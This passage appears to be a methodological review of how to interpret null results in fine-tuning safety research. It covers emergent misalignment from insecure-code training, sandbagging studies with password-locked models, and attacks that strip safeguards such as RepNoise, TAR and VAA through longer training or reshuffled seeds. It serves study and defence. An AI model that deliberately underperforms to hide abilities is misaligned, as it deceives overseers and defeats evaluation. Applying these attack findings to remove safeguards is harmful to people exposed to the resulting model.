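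The early checkpoints may also have been more affected than they looked. Schreiber and Goldstein call a checkpoint safe if its difference from the secure copy has a p-value of at least 0.05. They searched backwards from the end of the run and took the first checkpoint that met this standard, which favours checkpoints where chance hid a small difference.

Two of the early-stopped models also went through a harder test, with system prompts that told the model to be evil or malicious, or that mentioned insecure code. With the "evil" prompt, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 36% for the secure copy and 74% for the fully trained model, so most of its misalignment seems to have developed later. The early-stopped Qwen3-235B was much closer to the fully trained one. Across the evil, malicious and insecure-code prompts, it gave 43–48% misaligned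 answers, against 52–53% after full training and 21–27% for the secure copy. For Qwen3-235B, then, the null result at the early checkpoint came partly from a test that was too gentle to reveal misalignment that was mostly already there.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports a similar result in GPT-4o, which was trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The conversations nearly removed the misalignment on standard questions. Adding a system prompt about coding made misaligned answers ten times as common, though still rare at 0.41%. Before trying a stronger run, it may be worth asking the safety questions in a prompt that resembles the training data.

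Raising the dose won't help if the study measures the wrong outcome. After full training on insecure code, GPT-4o scored 26.9% on a test of deception, while a copy trained on secure code scored 50.0%. But the two refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate, 98.1% for the insecure copy and 99.0% for the secure one. A study that measured only refusals would have found almost no difference, even though the training had clearly changed the model.

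### How late the change comes

Misalignment doesn't always lag so far behind the task. Schreiber and Goldstein also fine-tuned their 12 models on reckless medical advice, and all 12 became misaligned. In the 11 models that had a clean checkpoint, the last clean one came within the first four steps, when the training loss had covered on average 39% of its eventual fall. A manipulation check that required 90% of the learning would have been enough for this data. They suggest that the difference depends on how close the training data are to the safety test. Reckless medical advice is about harming people, and so are many of the test's sentence openings, whereas insecure code is only indirectly connected to them.

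If that's right, task performance is a poor guide in studies that look for an effect far from the training data, which are the studies where a null result would be most interesting.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual pattern in Qwen and Phi models. For most combinations of model and data, misalignment rose steadily as the training loss fell. They also fine-tuned one Qwen model on risky financial advice using various learning-rate schedules. On their larger sets of test questions, runs that reached a similar loss had similar alignment scores, within about 2 to 5 points out of 100.

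The two findings may be compatible. A task score can reach its ceiling while the loss keeps falling, because the model is still becoming more confident in answers it already gets right. Misalignment could then grow steadily as the loss falls, yet seem to appear late when compared with the task score. A researcher who sees the task score level off should therefore check whether the loss has levelled off too.

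For now, the dependable way to detect a change in safety is to run the safety test at many checkpoints, because signals inside the model may be unreliable. In a 2025 study of emergent misalignment in small models, Turner and colleagues reported a sharp transition during training, visible in the direction of the adapter's weights. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the misalignment in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model but found that such transitions did not consistently accompany it.

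### Whether the unaffected models had enough training

Seven of Schreiber and Goldstein's 12 models showed no misalignment on any seed tested after fine-tuning on insecure code. They attribute this mainly to model size. Larger models were more affected (a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models, including GPT-4o), and only models above 200 billion parameters were affected consistently. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the effect may not appear reliably below a certain size.

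The study trained every model for a single epoch, at a learning rate chosen by a rule of thumb, and did not raise the dose for the models that showed no change. In three of the seven affected runs, the last checkpoint without misalignment came at step 28, 32 or 36 of 43. A model that would have become misaligned at step 50 would therefore count as resistant. If smaller models need more steps, part of the correlation with size reflects a difference in the dose they require.

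Training on insecure code changed at least three of the seven models that showed no misalignment. GPT-OSS-120B and both versions of Llama-3.1-8B became significantly less truthful than their secure copies at some point. The medical runs also show that the sentence-completion test can detect misalignment in small models. But these results don't show how close the code training came to the dose that would have misaligned the seven models.

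Some of the null results were also imprecise. On one seed, the insecure copy of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base scored 1.34 points below the secure copy, a larger gap than in either run of Qwen3-235B. This result counted as no misalignment because the scores varied too much for the gap to be significant (p = 0.205).

Small models can become misaligned after other training. Turner and colleagues created datasets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) reports that Turner and colleagues used these datasets to misalign models of up to 14 billion parameters with full fine-tuning, and a 32-billion-parameter model with LoRA. Later studies got similar results in other small models. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained a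 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same three subjects and got misaligned answers 39%, 51% and 42% of the time. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports rates above 40% for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on wrong advice about cars, careers or education.

So size alone doesn't protect a model. But more insecure code might still not have misaligned Schreiber and Goldstein's small models, because the datasets differ in kind as well as in strength. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) cites Turner and colleagues as finding that, in the Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3 families, insecure code misaligned only the versions specialised for coding. The format of the data also matters. When Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, changed only the form of several datasets, for example by rewriting bad medical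 advice as the output of short computer programs, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

Diluting the data has a similar effect. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on Turner and colleagues' datasets mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. Five showed negligible misalignment. The mixture is part of the dose, so a report that gives only the learning rate and the number of steps is incomplete.

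### A null result that survived escalation

Drake and Eberstadt come closest to separating a weak dose from a real lack of effect. They fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code and found that only 0.3% of the chat version's answers to eight unrelated questions were misaligned. They then repeated the training at learning rates of 1, 2 and 5×10⁻⁵ for one to three epochs. The highest dose was 2.5 times their usual learning rate for three times the usual training length. At every dose, at most 1.6% of coherent written answers were misaligned.

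Other measurements make this null result hard to dismiss. The model learned its task. The share of its answers that contained insecure code rose from 3.1% at step 11 to 13.9% at step 67, then stayed near 11% to the end of the run, so training had reached the second stopping point. The training code and the test were evidently working too. When Drake and Eberstadt trained the same model on bad medical advice, about 22% of its answers were misaligned. They also reproduced an earlier result with the coding version of the model, finding 6.6% misaligned answers where the original study had found 4.7%.

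Drake and Eberstadt got a different result when they switched to LoRA. With the same model and the same insecure code, 3.4% of answers were misaligned. In a further comparison, the rate fell from 10.4% with a rank-1 adapter to 1.3% with a rank-64 adapter. They hypothesize that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training makes the model's whole character worse instead, while full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill alone. Their comparison of ranks covers only one family of models.

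Whatever the explanation, the result makes it hard to treat "the dose" as a single scale. Most people would call full fine-tuning a stronger intervention than a rank-1 adapter, but a researcher who therefore tried only full fine-tuning would have missed the effect. The null result holds for full fine-tuning of this model on insecure code, over the range of learning rates and training lengths tested. It does not support the broader claim that "insecure code does not misalign Qwen2.5-32B".

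The comparison of ranks also included smaller models. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, fine-tuning on insecure code produced misaligned answers at most about 2% of the time at any rank, while full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 24% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned. This makes it more likely that the data explains why Schreiber and Goldstein's small models were unaffected. But Drake and Eberstadt varied the rank, not the number of steps, so a longer run might still change the result.

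### Six safeguards under a longer attack

Raising the dose matters even more in tests of safeguards, because an attacker who has downloaded a model's weights decides how long to train. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 methods meant to keep a model safe under harmful fine-tuning. Some aim to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour, while others aim to ruin its general ability if someone tries to teach it that behaviour. They argue that all of the methods prepare for a limited attacker, for instance by simulating a few steps of harmful training or by making the model robust to small changes in its weights. Nothing keeps the protection in place once training moves the model beyond that range.

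Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the methods on four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Researchers already knew that two other safeguards, TAR and RepNoise, could fail when an attacker merely changed the random seed. Zloczower and colleagues used a simple attack and let it run for three epochs, or 3,375 steps, training each protected model with LoRA on 9,000 harmful questions and answers at learning rates of 10⁻⁵, 3×10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. That made 72 runs, plus 12 on the undefended models. At 21 checkpoints in each run, they had the model answer 1,000 held-out harmful prompts and scored each reply from 0 to 1 for how useful it was to the person asking. They measured general ability with 600 multiple-choice questions.

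In all 72 runs, the protected model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372. After three epochs on Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the six protected models had harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model had a score of 0.528, so the safeguards made almost no difference.

"All 72" is less impressive than it sounds, since the smallest increase was only 0.022 and each run used one random seed. The comparison with the undefended models is more informative, and so is the measure of general ability. These four examples are from the highest learning rate:

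| Safeguard and model | Harmfulness | General ability, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 to 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 to 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 to 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never above 0.069 | 0.425 to 0.378 |

Vaccine clearly fails as a safeguard on Llama-2, because the attacker ends up with a model that is both more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is one of the methods designed to ruin the model under attack. On Zephyr, the attack lowered capability by about seven points, which probably wouldn't deter anyone.

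VAA on Qwen3 is harder to classify. The attack made the model more harmful for a while, but by the end the model answered school questions no better than guessing, and its harmfulness had fallen again. A model that can't answer school questions can't give much useful help with a crime either. One might overestimate the safeguard's resistance from the final harmfulness score alone, or the attacker's gain from the peak alone.

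### The exception

VAA on Zephyr is the only clear case in which harmfulness stayed low throughout. VAA trains the model on safe answers while perturbing its weights, and emphasizes the examples that harmful fine-tuning would make it forget first. The protected Zephyr's harmfulness score was 0.069 or less at every checkpoint and at all three learning rates.

The protected model was also much weaker than the original before the attack, with a general ability of 0.425 compared with 0.664. Part of its low harmfulness may therefore come from giving poor answers to everything. The scoring method can't distinguish this from resistance to the attack, because it gives higher scores to replies that are more useful to the attacker. It would help to test whether the protected model could still give detailed, helpful replies to harmless requests of similar difficulty, and to measure its loss on the attacker's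 training examples. If that loss fell as far as it did in the undefended Zephyr, the model had learned the harmful answers and something else kept them out of its replies. If the loss hardly fell, VAA had blocked the learning itself.

General ability fell a little further during the attack, to 0.378 at the highest rate, but it did not collapse. The run ended after three epochs, before reaching the third stopping point, and Zloczower and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether VAA on Zephyr would survive a longer attack. They also repeated the same 9,000 examples in each epoch, so a run with fresh harmful data might have succeeded. The null result applies to one safeguard on one model at that dose, and using that safeguard would considerably reduce the model's general ability.

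### The objection that any model breaks eventually

One might object that this procedure can never produce a null result, because any model will change if trained hard enough, so a researcher who keeps raising the dose will eventually find an effect.

A limit on how much general ability the model may lose is meant to ensure that a change counts only if it appears while the model still works. If a model can barely answer anything, its harmful answers are not evidence that maths training, for example, weakens refusals. A loss of two points is plainly tolerable and a fall to guessing is not, but where to set the limit between them is a judgement, so researchers should choose it before they see the safety results. Otherwise they can dismiss a run that shows a change as broken if they want a null result, or keep it if they want an effect.

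A copy trained on harmless data helps with the cases in between. On the sentence-completion test, GPT-4o scored 91.8% before fine-tuning, 90.4% after training on secure code and 77.0% after training on insecure code. Training on code in general accounts for 1.4 points of the drop, and the insecure content for the other 13.4. Schreiber and Goldstein found the opposite in DeepSeek-V3.1. When the system prompt mentioned secure or insecure code, the secure copy gave misaligned answers 60–64% of the time, compared with 36–45% for the early-stopped insecure copy. Anyone who tested only the insecure copy would have attributed its misaligned answers to the insecure code, even though training on secure code produced them at least as often.

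The objection is stronger when applied to safeguards. No safeguard on released weights can withstand unlimited training, but one that makes an attack require much more training can still be worth having. Researchers can measure this by comparing how much training the protected and undefended models need to reach the same harmfulness. If the undefended model gets there in 100 steps and the protected one in 10,000, the attack takes a hundred times as much training, and some attackers will give up. Zloczower and colleagues found little sign of such a delay. In most of their runs, harmfulness rose within the first epoch, over about the same amount of training as in the undefended model.

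## Runs known to work, and the size of change a null rules out

If a model's refusals never weaken as the amount of maths training increases, the researcher has a null result but no evidence that the experiment could have detected a change. A positive-control run can provide that evidence. The researcher trains a model on a dataset known to weaken refusals, using the same training code, then loads it in the same way and tests it with the same prompts and judge. If refusals fall, all of those parts work. If they don't, something in the set-up may be broken, and the null result for maths means little until the researcher has found the cause.

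The maths run still needs its own manipulation check, since the control would succeed even if the program had masked every maths answer.

### A control from 2023 and its successors

The best-known source of such a control is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023). They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on sets of at most 100 harmful requests with compliant answers. They gave each model 330 other forbidden requests and had GPT-4 score the replies from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share of replies with the worst score rose from 0.3% to 80% in Llama-2 and from 1.8% to 92% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their runs on ordinary instruction data, which provided a control for Eiras and colleagues, had a smaller effect, raising the share in GPT-3.5 Turbo to between 24% and 32%.

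A control that worked on those models may not work on later ones. In 2025, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-4o-mini on the same two ordinary instruction datasets that had weakened GPT-3.5 Turbo. This time the model became less harmful. They suspect that OpenAI had added safeguards to the service. A researcher who trained GPT-4o-mini on maths through that service, and cited the 2023 results as proof that the experiment could detect a loss of refusals, might have been measuring OpenAI's safeguards. The control has to run on the same model and service, at about the same time.

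Many recent studies use Turner and colleagues' datasets of bad advice instead. The questions are ordinary, so the model never sees a harmful request in training, but it can still refuse such requests less often afterward. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on the bad medical advice and gave it 35 harmful requests. The model refused 62% of them, compared with 79% after training on correct answers to the same medical questions and 87% before any fine-tuning. With so few requests, the gap between 79% and 87% could be chance.

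### Models with a known hidden ability

Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model to find out whether it has a dangerous ability that it doesn't normally show. If its score stays low after training, they conclude that it lacks the ability. That conclusion could be wrong if the training was poor or the model is sandbagging (deliberately performing below its true level). A positive control for such a study is a model known to have the ability and to hide it.

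In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so a researcher can fine-tune the model without the password and measure how much of that score comes back.

Fine-tuning usually recovered most of the locked model's ability. On tasks with long answers, such as writing code, one correct example was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples written by a weaker model recovered only part of the ability, however many there were. Reinforcement learning needs no examples, but its success depended on how good the locked model's answers already were. It recovered most of the ability to write code. It did worse on maths, where the locked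 model hardly ever produced a correct solution for the training to reward. When the locked model produced random text, reinforcement learning recovered none of the ability.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder by turning it into a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, two of them locked, and the other had to work out which were hiding abilities. Fine-tuning on a single correct example of a task fully restored both locked models' performance on that task. Two other kinds of training failed in ways that matter for interpreting null results.

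One of the locked models, called Oak, underperformed only on a set of hacking challenges. Training it on other tasks hardly changed its score on those challenges. During the contest, the second team had no time to set up training on the challenges themselves, and it wrongly concluded that Oak was not underperforming.

The second team also trained the models to stop refusing harmful requests, because earlier studies had unlocked hidden abilities this way. Refusals dropped almost to zero, so the training clearly took effect, but scores on most of the ability tests fell. The passwords showed that these models did have hidden abilities, but a researcher testing an unfamiliar model might have taken the same results as good evidence that it had none.

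A higher score after training doesn't prove that a model was hiding something, either. One of the honest models gained 10 points on a science test after training on a single example. Oak gained about 35 points on the hacking challenges, but the password alone raised its score by only 13, so some of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock.

Later work has tried stronger locks. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration Hacking*, found that fine-tuning on correct examples recovered abilities from strongly locked models but reinforcement learning did not. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) installs four kinds of lock in models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and confirms that each model keeps its accuracy when the prompt switches the lock off. One kind uses circuit breaking, which pushes a model's internal representations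 away from their original values. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses five kinds and treats the circuit-broken one as the limit of its own method, which does not change the weights. Fine-tuning remains the standard for comparison, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted approach and a strong one.

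Unlocking a locked model doesn't guarantee that the same method will work on a model that hides an ability for its own reasons. Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models needed two to four times as much data to unlock if they had learned the lock from the start of training rather than later through fine-tuning. Most locked models in these studies acquired their locks through fine-tuning, so they may be easier to unlock than a model that learned to underperform during its original training. Taylor and colleagues similarly warn that success on locked models is only a minimum requirement for an elicitation method. If a method fails on them, researchers should distrust its null results elsewhere.

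### Controls of different strengths

Even a poor test can detect a control that removes most refusals. Suppose a test has 20 harmful requests and the starting model refuses all of them. If the control makes the model answer 80% of such requests, the test will almost certainly show a change. If maths training makes the model answer 3% of such requests, the test will show no change 54% of the time (0.97²⁰).

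The solution is to run several controls, from strong to weak, and find the weakest one the test can detect. These could be made by mixing examples of refusals into harmful training data, as Qi and colleagues did. Adding 10, 50 or 100 refusals to 100 harmful examples lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 92% to 72%, 26% and 23%, respectively. But the extra examples also lengthened training, so these runs differ in more than the share of harmful data.

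Kaplan avoided this problem by keeping the questions and the amount of training the same. Each run used the same 6,000 medical questions, and only the share with harmful answers changed. The main test asked whether the model would turn down money, access or influence that its task didn't require, using 30 questions in six wordings each. Kaplan measured how much less often each model gave the acceptable answer than a model trained only on correct advice. Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and Kaplan tested it with this reasoning switched on and off:

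| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in acceptable answers, reasoning on (points) | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
| Change in acceptable answers, reasoning off (points) | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

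With reasoning on, the test could detect the 90% run but not the 75% run. If a different fine-tune gives a null result, the researcher can say that its effect was smaller than the 90% run's. With reasoning off, the test could detect even the 50% run, so a null result would rule out an effect as large as that run's.

The table also shows how a single strong control could mislead. Suppose a researcher tests only with reasoning on and uses the model trained entirely on harmful answers as the control. The control succeeds, falling by 12 points. The 75% run then gives a null result, and the researcher concludes that the model resists data that is three-quarters harmful. But with reasoning off, the 75% model falls by 30 points. A manipulation check with reasoning on would also have misled the researcher, because the model gave harmful answers to only 2% of new medical questions and seemed to have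 learned little.

The null result at 75% holds for people who use the model with reasoning on, but not for those who switch reasoning off to save time and money. Kaplan suggests that the fine-tuning, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers directly. The model's original safety training may also regain influence while it reasons. In a separate experiment, just 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the fall at 75% from 21 points to 5.

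Kaplan tested two small models and usually trained only one run per dose, so the exact dose at which the effect appears may not hold elsewhere. The comparison of reasoning on and off at 75% is more reliable because it uses the same weights and the difference is large.

### Random seeds and temperature

The reasoning setting had a large effect that was easy to see once Kaplan looked for it. Other features of an experiment shift safety scores less, but these shifts may still be as large as the change a researcher is looking for. One such feature is the random seed, a number that fixes chance details of training such as the order of the examples.

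Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on two ordinary instruction datasets, repeating each combination with five seeds. In the most variable case, a Llama model after four epochs fulfilled 73% of 440 unsafe requests with one seed and 82% with another, using an otherwise identical recipe.

A range of 9 points across five runs implies a standard deviation of roughly 4 points. The average of five such runs would be uncertain by about 5 points in either direction, and a single run by more. Adding prompts would not reduce this uncertainty much.

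These figures come from the extreme case, and variation may be much smaller elsewhere. Kaplan trained two models with different seeds at each of the 75% and 100% doses, and each pair differed by about a point or less on the main test. The seeds didn't affect Fraser and colleagues' main conclusion, since every fine-tuned model was much more harmful than its starting model. Seed variation matters most when a study reports a small change or none.

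Part of the variation comes from randomness in how a model generates text. At a temperature of 0, a model always outputs the most probable next token, while at higher temperatures the token is selected partly at random. Fraser and colleagues ran the whole test five times on single models at a temperature of 0.7, and the scores generally varied more for fine-tuned models than for the starting models.

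Using a temperature of 0 removes this variation but can hide a real change. Suppose a model always opens its reply to some request with "Sure" or "Sorry", and fine-tuning raises the chance of "Sure" from 5% to 40%. At a temperature of 0, the model would open with "Sorry" every time, both before and after fine-tuning. At 0.7, the fine-tuned model would often comply. Fraser and colleagues found that their Llama models were more harmful on average at 0.7 than at 0, though the ranges across seeds overlapped. They found no clear difference in their Mistral models. They recommend testing at every setting that users can choose.

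Fraser and colleagues also ask reviewers to consider whether five runs of one model might be worth more than single runs of five models. For a null result, five runs of one model are probably worth more, because single runs of five models show whether the finding is widespread but can't show whether any one of the five would have changed with another seed.

### From 480 refusals to 474

Suppose a model refuses 480 of 500 harmful requests before fine-tuning and 474 afterwards. The refusal rate has gone from 96.0% to 94.8%, a fall of 1.2 points. If the two sets of replies are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

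√(0.96 × 0.04 / 500 + 0.948 × 0.052 / 500) ≈ 0.0132, or 1.32 points

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, from a fall of 3.8 points to a rise of 1.4. The data rule out a fall of more than about 4 points, but not a smaller one. Because the interval includes zero, many papers would make the broader claim that fine-tuning did not significantly change refusals.

The starting model gave 20 harmful answers, or 4.0%. A fall of 3.8 points in refusals would raise that to 7.8%, so the data are compatible with fine-tuning having nearly doubled the rate of harmful answers.

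The interval also covers only chance in sampling requests and replies. If scores vary between training seeds with a standard deviation of 2 points, half the figure from Fraser and colleagues' extreme case, the interval for a typical run of this recipe extends from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 3.5. The 500 requests must also differ from one another. Kaplan found that using several wordings of each question could triple the variance of a comparison. At triple the variance, 500 prompts would give only as much information as about 170 independent ones.

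### Pairing by prompt

Researchers normally give the same requests to both models, and they can use this to get a narrower interval. Most requests get the same result both times and say nothing about a change. The useful ones are those where the model refused before and complied after, or the reverse. Several different patterns could lie behind the same totals of 480 and 474:

| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | 95% interval for the change | p-value |
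|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | −2.2 to −0.2 points | 0.03 |
| 8 | 2 | −2.4 to 0.0 points | 0.11 |
| 16 | 10 | −3.2 to +0.8 points | 0.33 |

The p-values come from McNemar's test. Each is the probability that fair coin flips would give a split at least as uneven as the one between refusals lost and gained. Taylor and colleagues used the same test to confirm that their locked models performed better with the password.

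In the first row, six refusals disappeared and none appeared, which is unlikely to be chance. A paper that published only the totals would report no significant change, while its own data showed a small loss of refusals. (The intervals are approximate with so few changes.)

At a temperature above 0, some replies will change between runs even if the weights don't. Kaplan therefore ran every model twice on every question. The true difference between a model's two runs is zero, but their scores typically differed by about 3 points. For a refusal study, giving the starting model the 500 requests twice would show how many replies switch between refusing and complying by chance.

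The total can also hide a change that affects only one kind of request. If the 500 requests cover ten subjects equally and all six lost refusals concern fraud, refusals on that subject have dropped by 12 points. In a preliminary run, Kaplan averaged the scores from seven kinds of test and found no detectable change after harmful training, although the score on self-interest had fallen by about 18 points. Picking out the worst of seven results exaggerates the fall, so Kaplan wrote new questions on self-interest and tested again. The score on those fell by 12 points, which was still a clear change.

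### Equivalence testing

A p-value above 0.05 doesn't show that two models are the same, because a small enough study will nearly always produce one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) found the words "no effect" in 108 articles from one psychology journal, and almost all of them based the claim on a non-significant result. In an equivalence test, the researcher states how large a change would matter and then checks whether the data rule out a change that large.

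The method comes from drug research, where companies want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. According to *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, it became popular in psychology when researchers repeated doubtful experiments, such as Daryl Bem's studies of whether people can foresee the future, and needed a way to interpret null results.

For refusals, the procedure would be:

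1. Before the experiment, choose the smallest change that would matter, for example 3 points in either direction.
2. Test whether the data rule out a fall of 3 points or more, accepting a 5% risk of error.
3. Test in the same way whether they rule out a rise of 3 points or more.
4. If both tests succeed, report that any change was smaller than 3 points.

This is the same as checking that the 90% interval lies entirely between −3 and +3. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two one-sided tests leaves out 5% at one end.

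With 480 and 474 refusals treated as independent, the 90% interval for the change runs from −3.4 to +1.0 percentage points. It crosses −3, the size of drop the researcher said would matter, so the study is inconclusive. There is neither evidence of a change nor good evidence that any change is small. If the researcher pairs the replies and finds 16 refusals lost and 10 gained, the interval runs from −2.9 to +0.5, which is good evidence that any change is smaller than 3 points. If six were lost and none gained, it runs from −2.0 to −0.4, so refusals have fallen, but by less than 3 points.

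The conclusion depends mostly on which limit is chosen. When neither theory nor practice suggests one, Lakens proposes using the smallest effect that the study has the resources to detect. That is reasonable for a psychologist with 100 volunteers, but in a safety study it would let a small test justify a loose limit. It would be better to base the limit on how much additional harm is acceptable. If a model refuses 96% of harmful requests, a limit of 3 percentage points means accepting a rise in harmful answers from 4% to 7%, which someone releasing the model to millions of people might not accept.

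Researchers should also set this limit in advance. Kaplan reports that the 75% run with reasoning on was within 3 points of the model trained on correct advice, but acknowledges that neither the reference limits nor the method of reporting them was set in advance. The figure is still useful because readers can compare it with their own limit.

If only a loss of refusals matters, the researcher can skip the third step and test only for a fall, which takes fewer prompts. This test would not detect a model that had started to refuse harmless requests as well, so that problem would need a separate test.

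Narrow limits need large tests. Lakens gives a formula for the sample size, which for rates becomes:

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.645 + 1.282)² / d²

p is the refusal rate, d is the limit, and n is the number of requests for each model. The two numbers in the bracket give a 5% risk of error and an 80% chance of success if nothing has really changed. At a refusal rate of 96%, a limit of 2 points needs about 1,640 requests, and a limit of 1 point needs about 6,600. Pairing reduces the number of requests needed by an amount that depends on how many replies change.

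Studies of emergent misalignment often need even more data because the rates are low. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent replies from each model. Many studies ask the same eight questions repeatedly. With thousands of replies, they can estimate the rate on those questions precisely, but that is a poor estimate of the rate on questions in general.

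### When the starting model refuses almost everything

If a model refuses nearly every request in a test, its score may barely change even if its tendency to refuse weakens considerably, which is called a ceiling effect. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the log-odds of refusing, ln(p / (1 − p)), by 2 for every request. On a blatantly harmful request, the chance of refusal might fall from 99.9% to 99.3%. On a request that the starting model refuses 80% of the time, it would fall to 35%. The log-odds fall equally in both cases, but the refusal rate on a test made up of requests like the first would fall by only 0.6 percentage points.

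Such a test can look more sensitive than it is, because scores near 100% vary little and so the interval around the change is narrow. With reasoning on, Qwen3.5-9B gave the acceptable answer about 95% of the time, and Kaplan's test could detect a change of about 3 points. With reasoning off, the rate was about 85%, and the test could detect only changes of 6.5 points or more. Yet it missed the effect of the 75% run with reasoning on and detected it easily with reasoning off. The ceiling explains part of this, since reasoning brought even the model trained on correct advice closer to 100%, but it can't explain a 30-point difference.

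A finer scale doesn't necessarily help. Kaplan had a second judge rate the answers from 1 to 7, in case they had become slightly worse without becoming unacceptable. With reasoning on, 97% of the answers from the model trained on correct advice got a 7. The judge could have given lower scores to the 75% run, but its average was practically the same.

It helps to choose requests that the starting model refuses often but not always. But a model often gives mixed responses to a request because the request is debatable, and some people would call it an improvement if fine-tuning made the model answer more of those. Clearly harmful requests in more persuasive wording are a better choice. The benchmark that Fraser and colleagues used includes such versions of its 440 requests, although they tested only the plain ones. A researcher can try the rewordings on the starting model, keep the types that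 it sometimes answers, and use the same set for the positive controls and the run under test.

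## Safeguards reported to survive fine-tuning

An obvious positive control for testing a safeguard is to run the same attack on a model without it. Two teams that published safeguards in 2024 made such comparisons. Their attacks worked on the comparison models and mostly failed on the protected ones, so both safeguards looked durable. Later that year, another team repeated some of the attacks and broke both safeguards, in some cases by changing only the order of the training examples.

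### What the two teams reported

*Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) introduced RepNoise, which is meant to stop people who download a chat model from training it to answer harmful questions. Before release, the developer trains the model to answer harmless prompts as before, to give harmful answers a low probability, and to turn the activations that harmful text produces into something close to random noise. Later training should then have no harmful information to build on.

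They protected Llama-2-7B-Chat in this way, then attacked it by fine-tuning it on 1,000 or 10,000 harmful questions and answers at three learning rates. A classifier scored the harmfulness of the replies from 0 to 1. After the attacks, the unprotected model's score rose from 0.05 to between 0.47 and 0.74, while the protected model scored between 0.08 and 0.13.

TAR (tampering attack resistance) mainly protects against the recovery of dangerous knowledge. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) first scrambled a model's activations on a subject such as biosecurity, so that the model could no longer answer questions about that subject. They then simulated 64-step fine-tuning attacks and adjusted the model's weights to make the attacks fail.

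They tested the result with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on weapons-related expert knowledge that is not dangerous in itself. On the biosecurity questions, where guessing would score 25%, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5% without TAR and 24.0% with it. After 28 different fine-tuning attacks, some of them 5,000 steps long, the average was 31.3%. The same attacks brought models with four other safeguards back to between 57% and 60%. The paper's original abstract claimed that attackers could not remove the safeguard even with thousands of steps of fine-tuning.

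Both papers also report weaknesses. TAR did not withstand attacks that used LoRA. RepNoise failed at higher learning rates and with more data, and an appendix shows that it was very sensitive to the random seed. At the highest learning rate in the main results, it survived three passes through 10,000 harmful examples with one seed but failed within a single pass with another. Rosati and colleagues say they left averages over seeds out of the main paper for this reason, but readers most need the averages and the range when a result varies this much.

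### The same attacks with different seeds

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested the protected models that the two teams had released. It began by repeating the original attacks with as few changes as possible.

The RepNoise code always presented the training examples in the same order and picked the most probable token when generating replies, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues kept the code, data and settings, but shuffled the examples and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful of the five runs scored almost the same as the undefended model. The scores that Rosati and colleagues had published fell within the range of the five runs, so their result was genuine, but other orders of the same examples would have given very different scores.

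For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks with five seeds each. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two failed completely and the third restored the biosecurity score to only about 45%. In the repeats, the best run of each attack scored above 60%, not far below the model's score before TAR.

Picking the best of five runs can't explain these scores, though it does exaggerate a result when the runs differ only by noise. The biosecurity test has 1,273 questions, so a guessing model's score would have a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the best of five such scores would typically be 26% or 27%.

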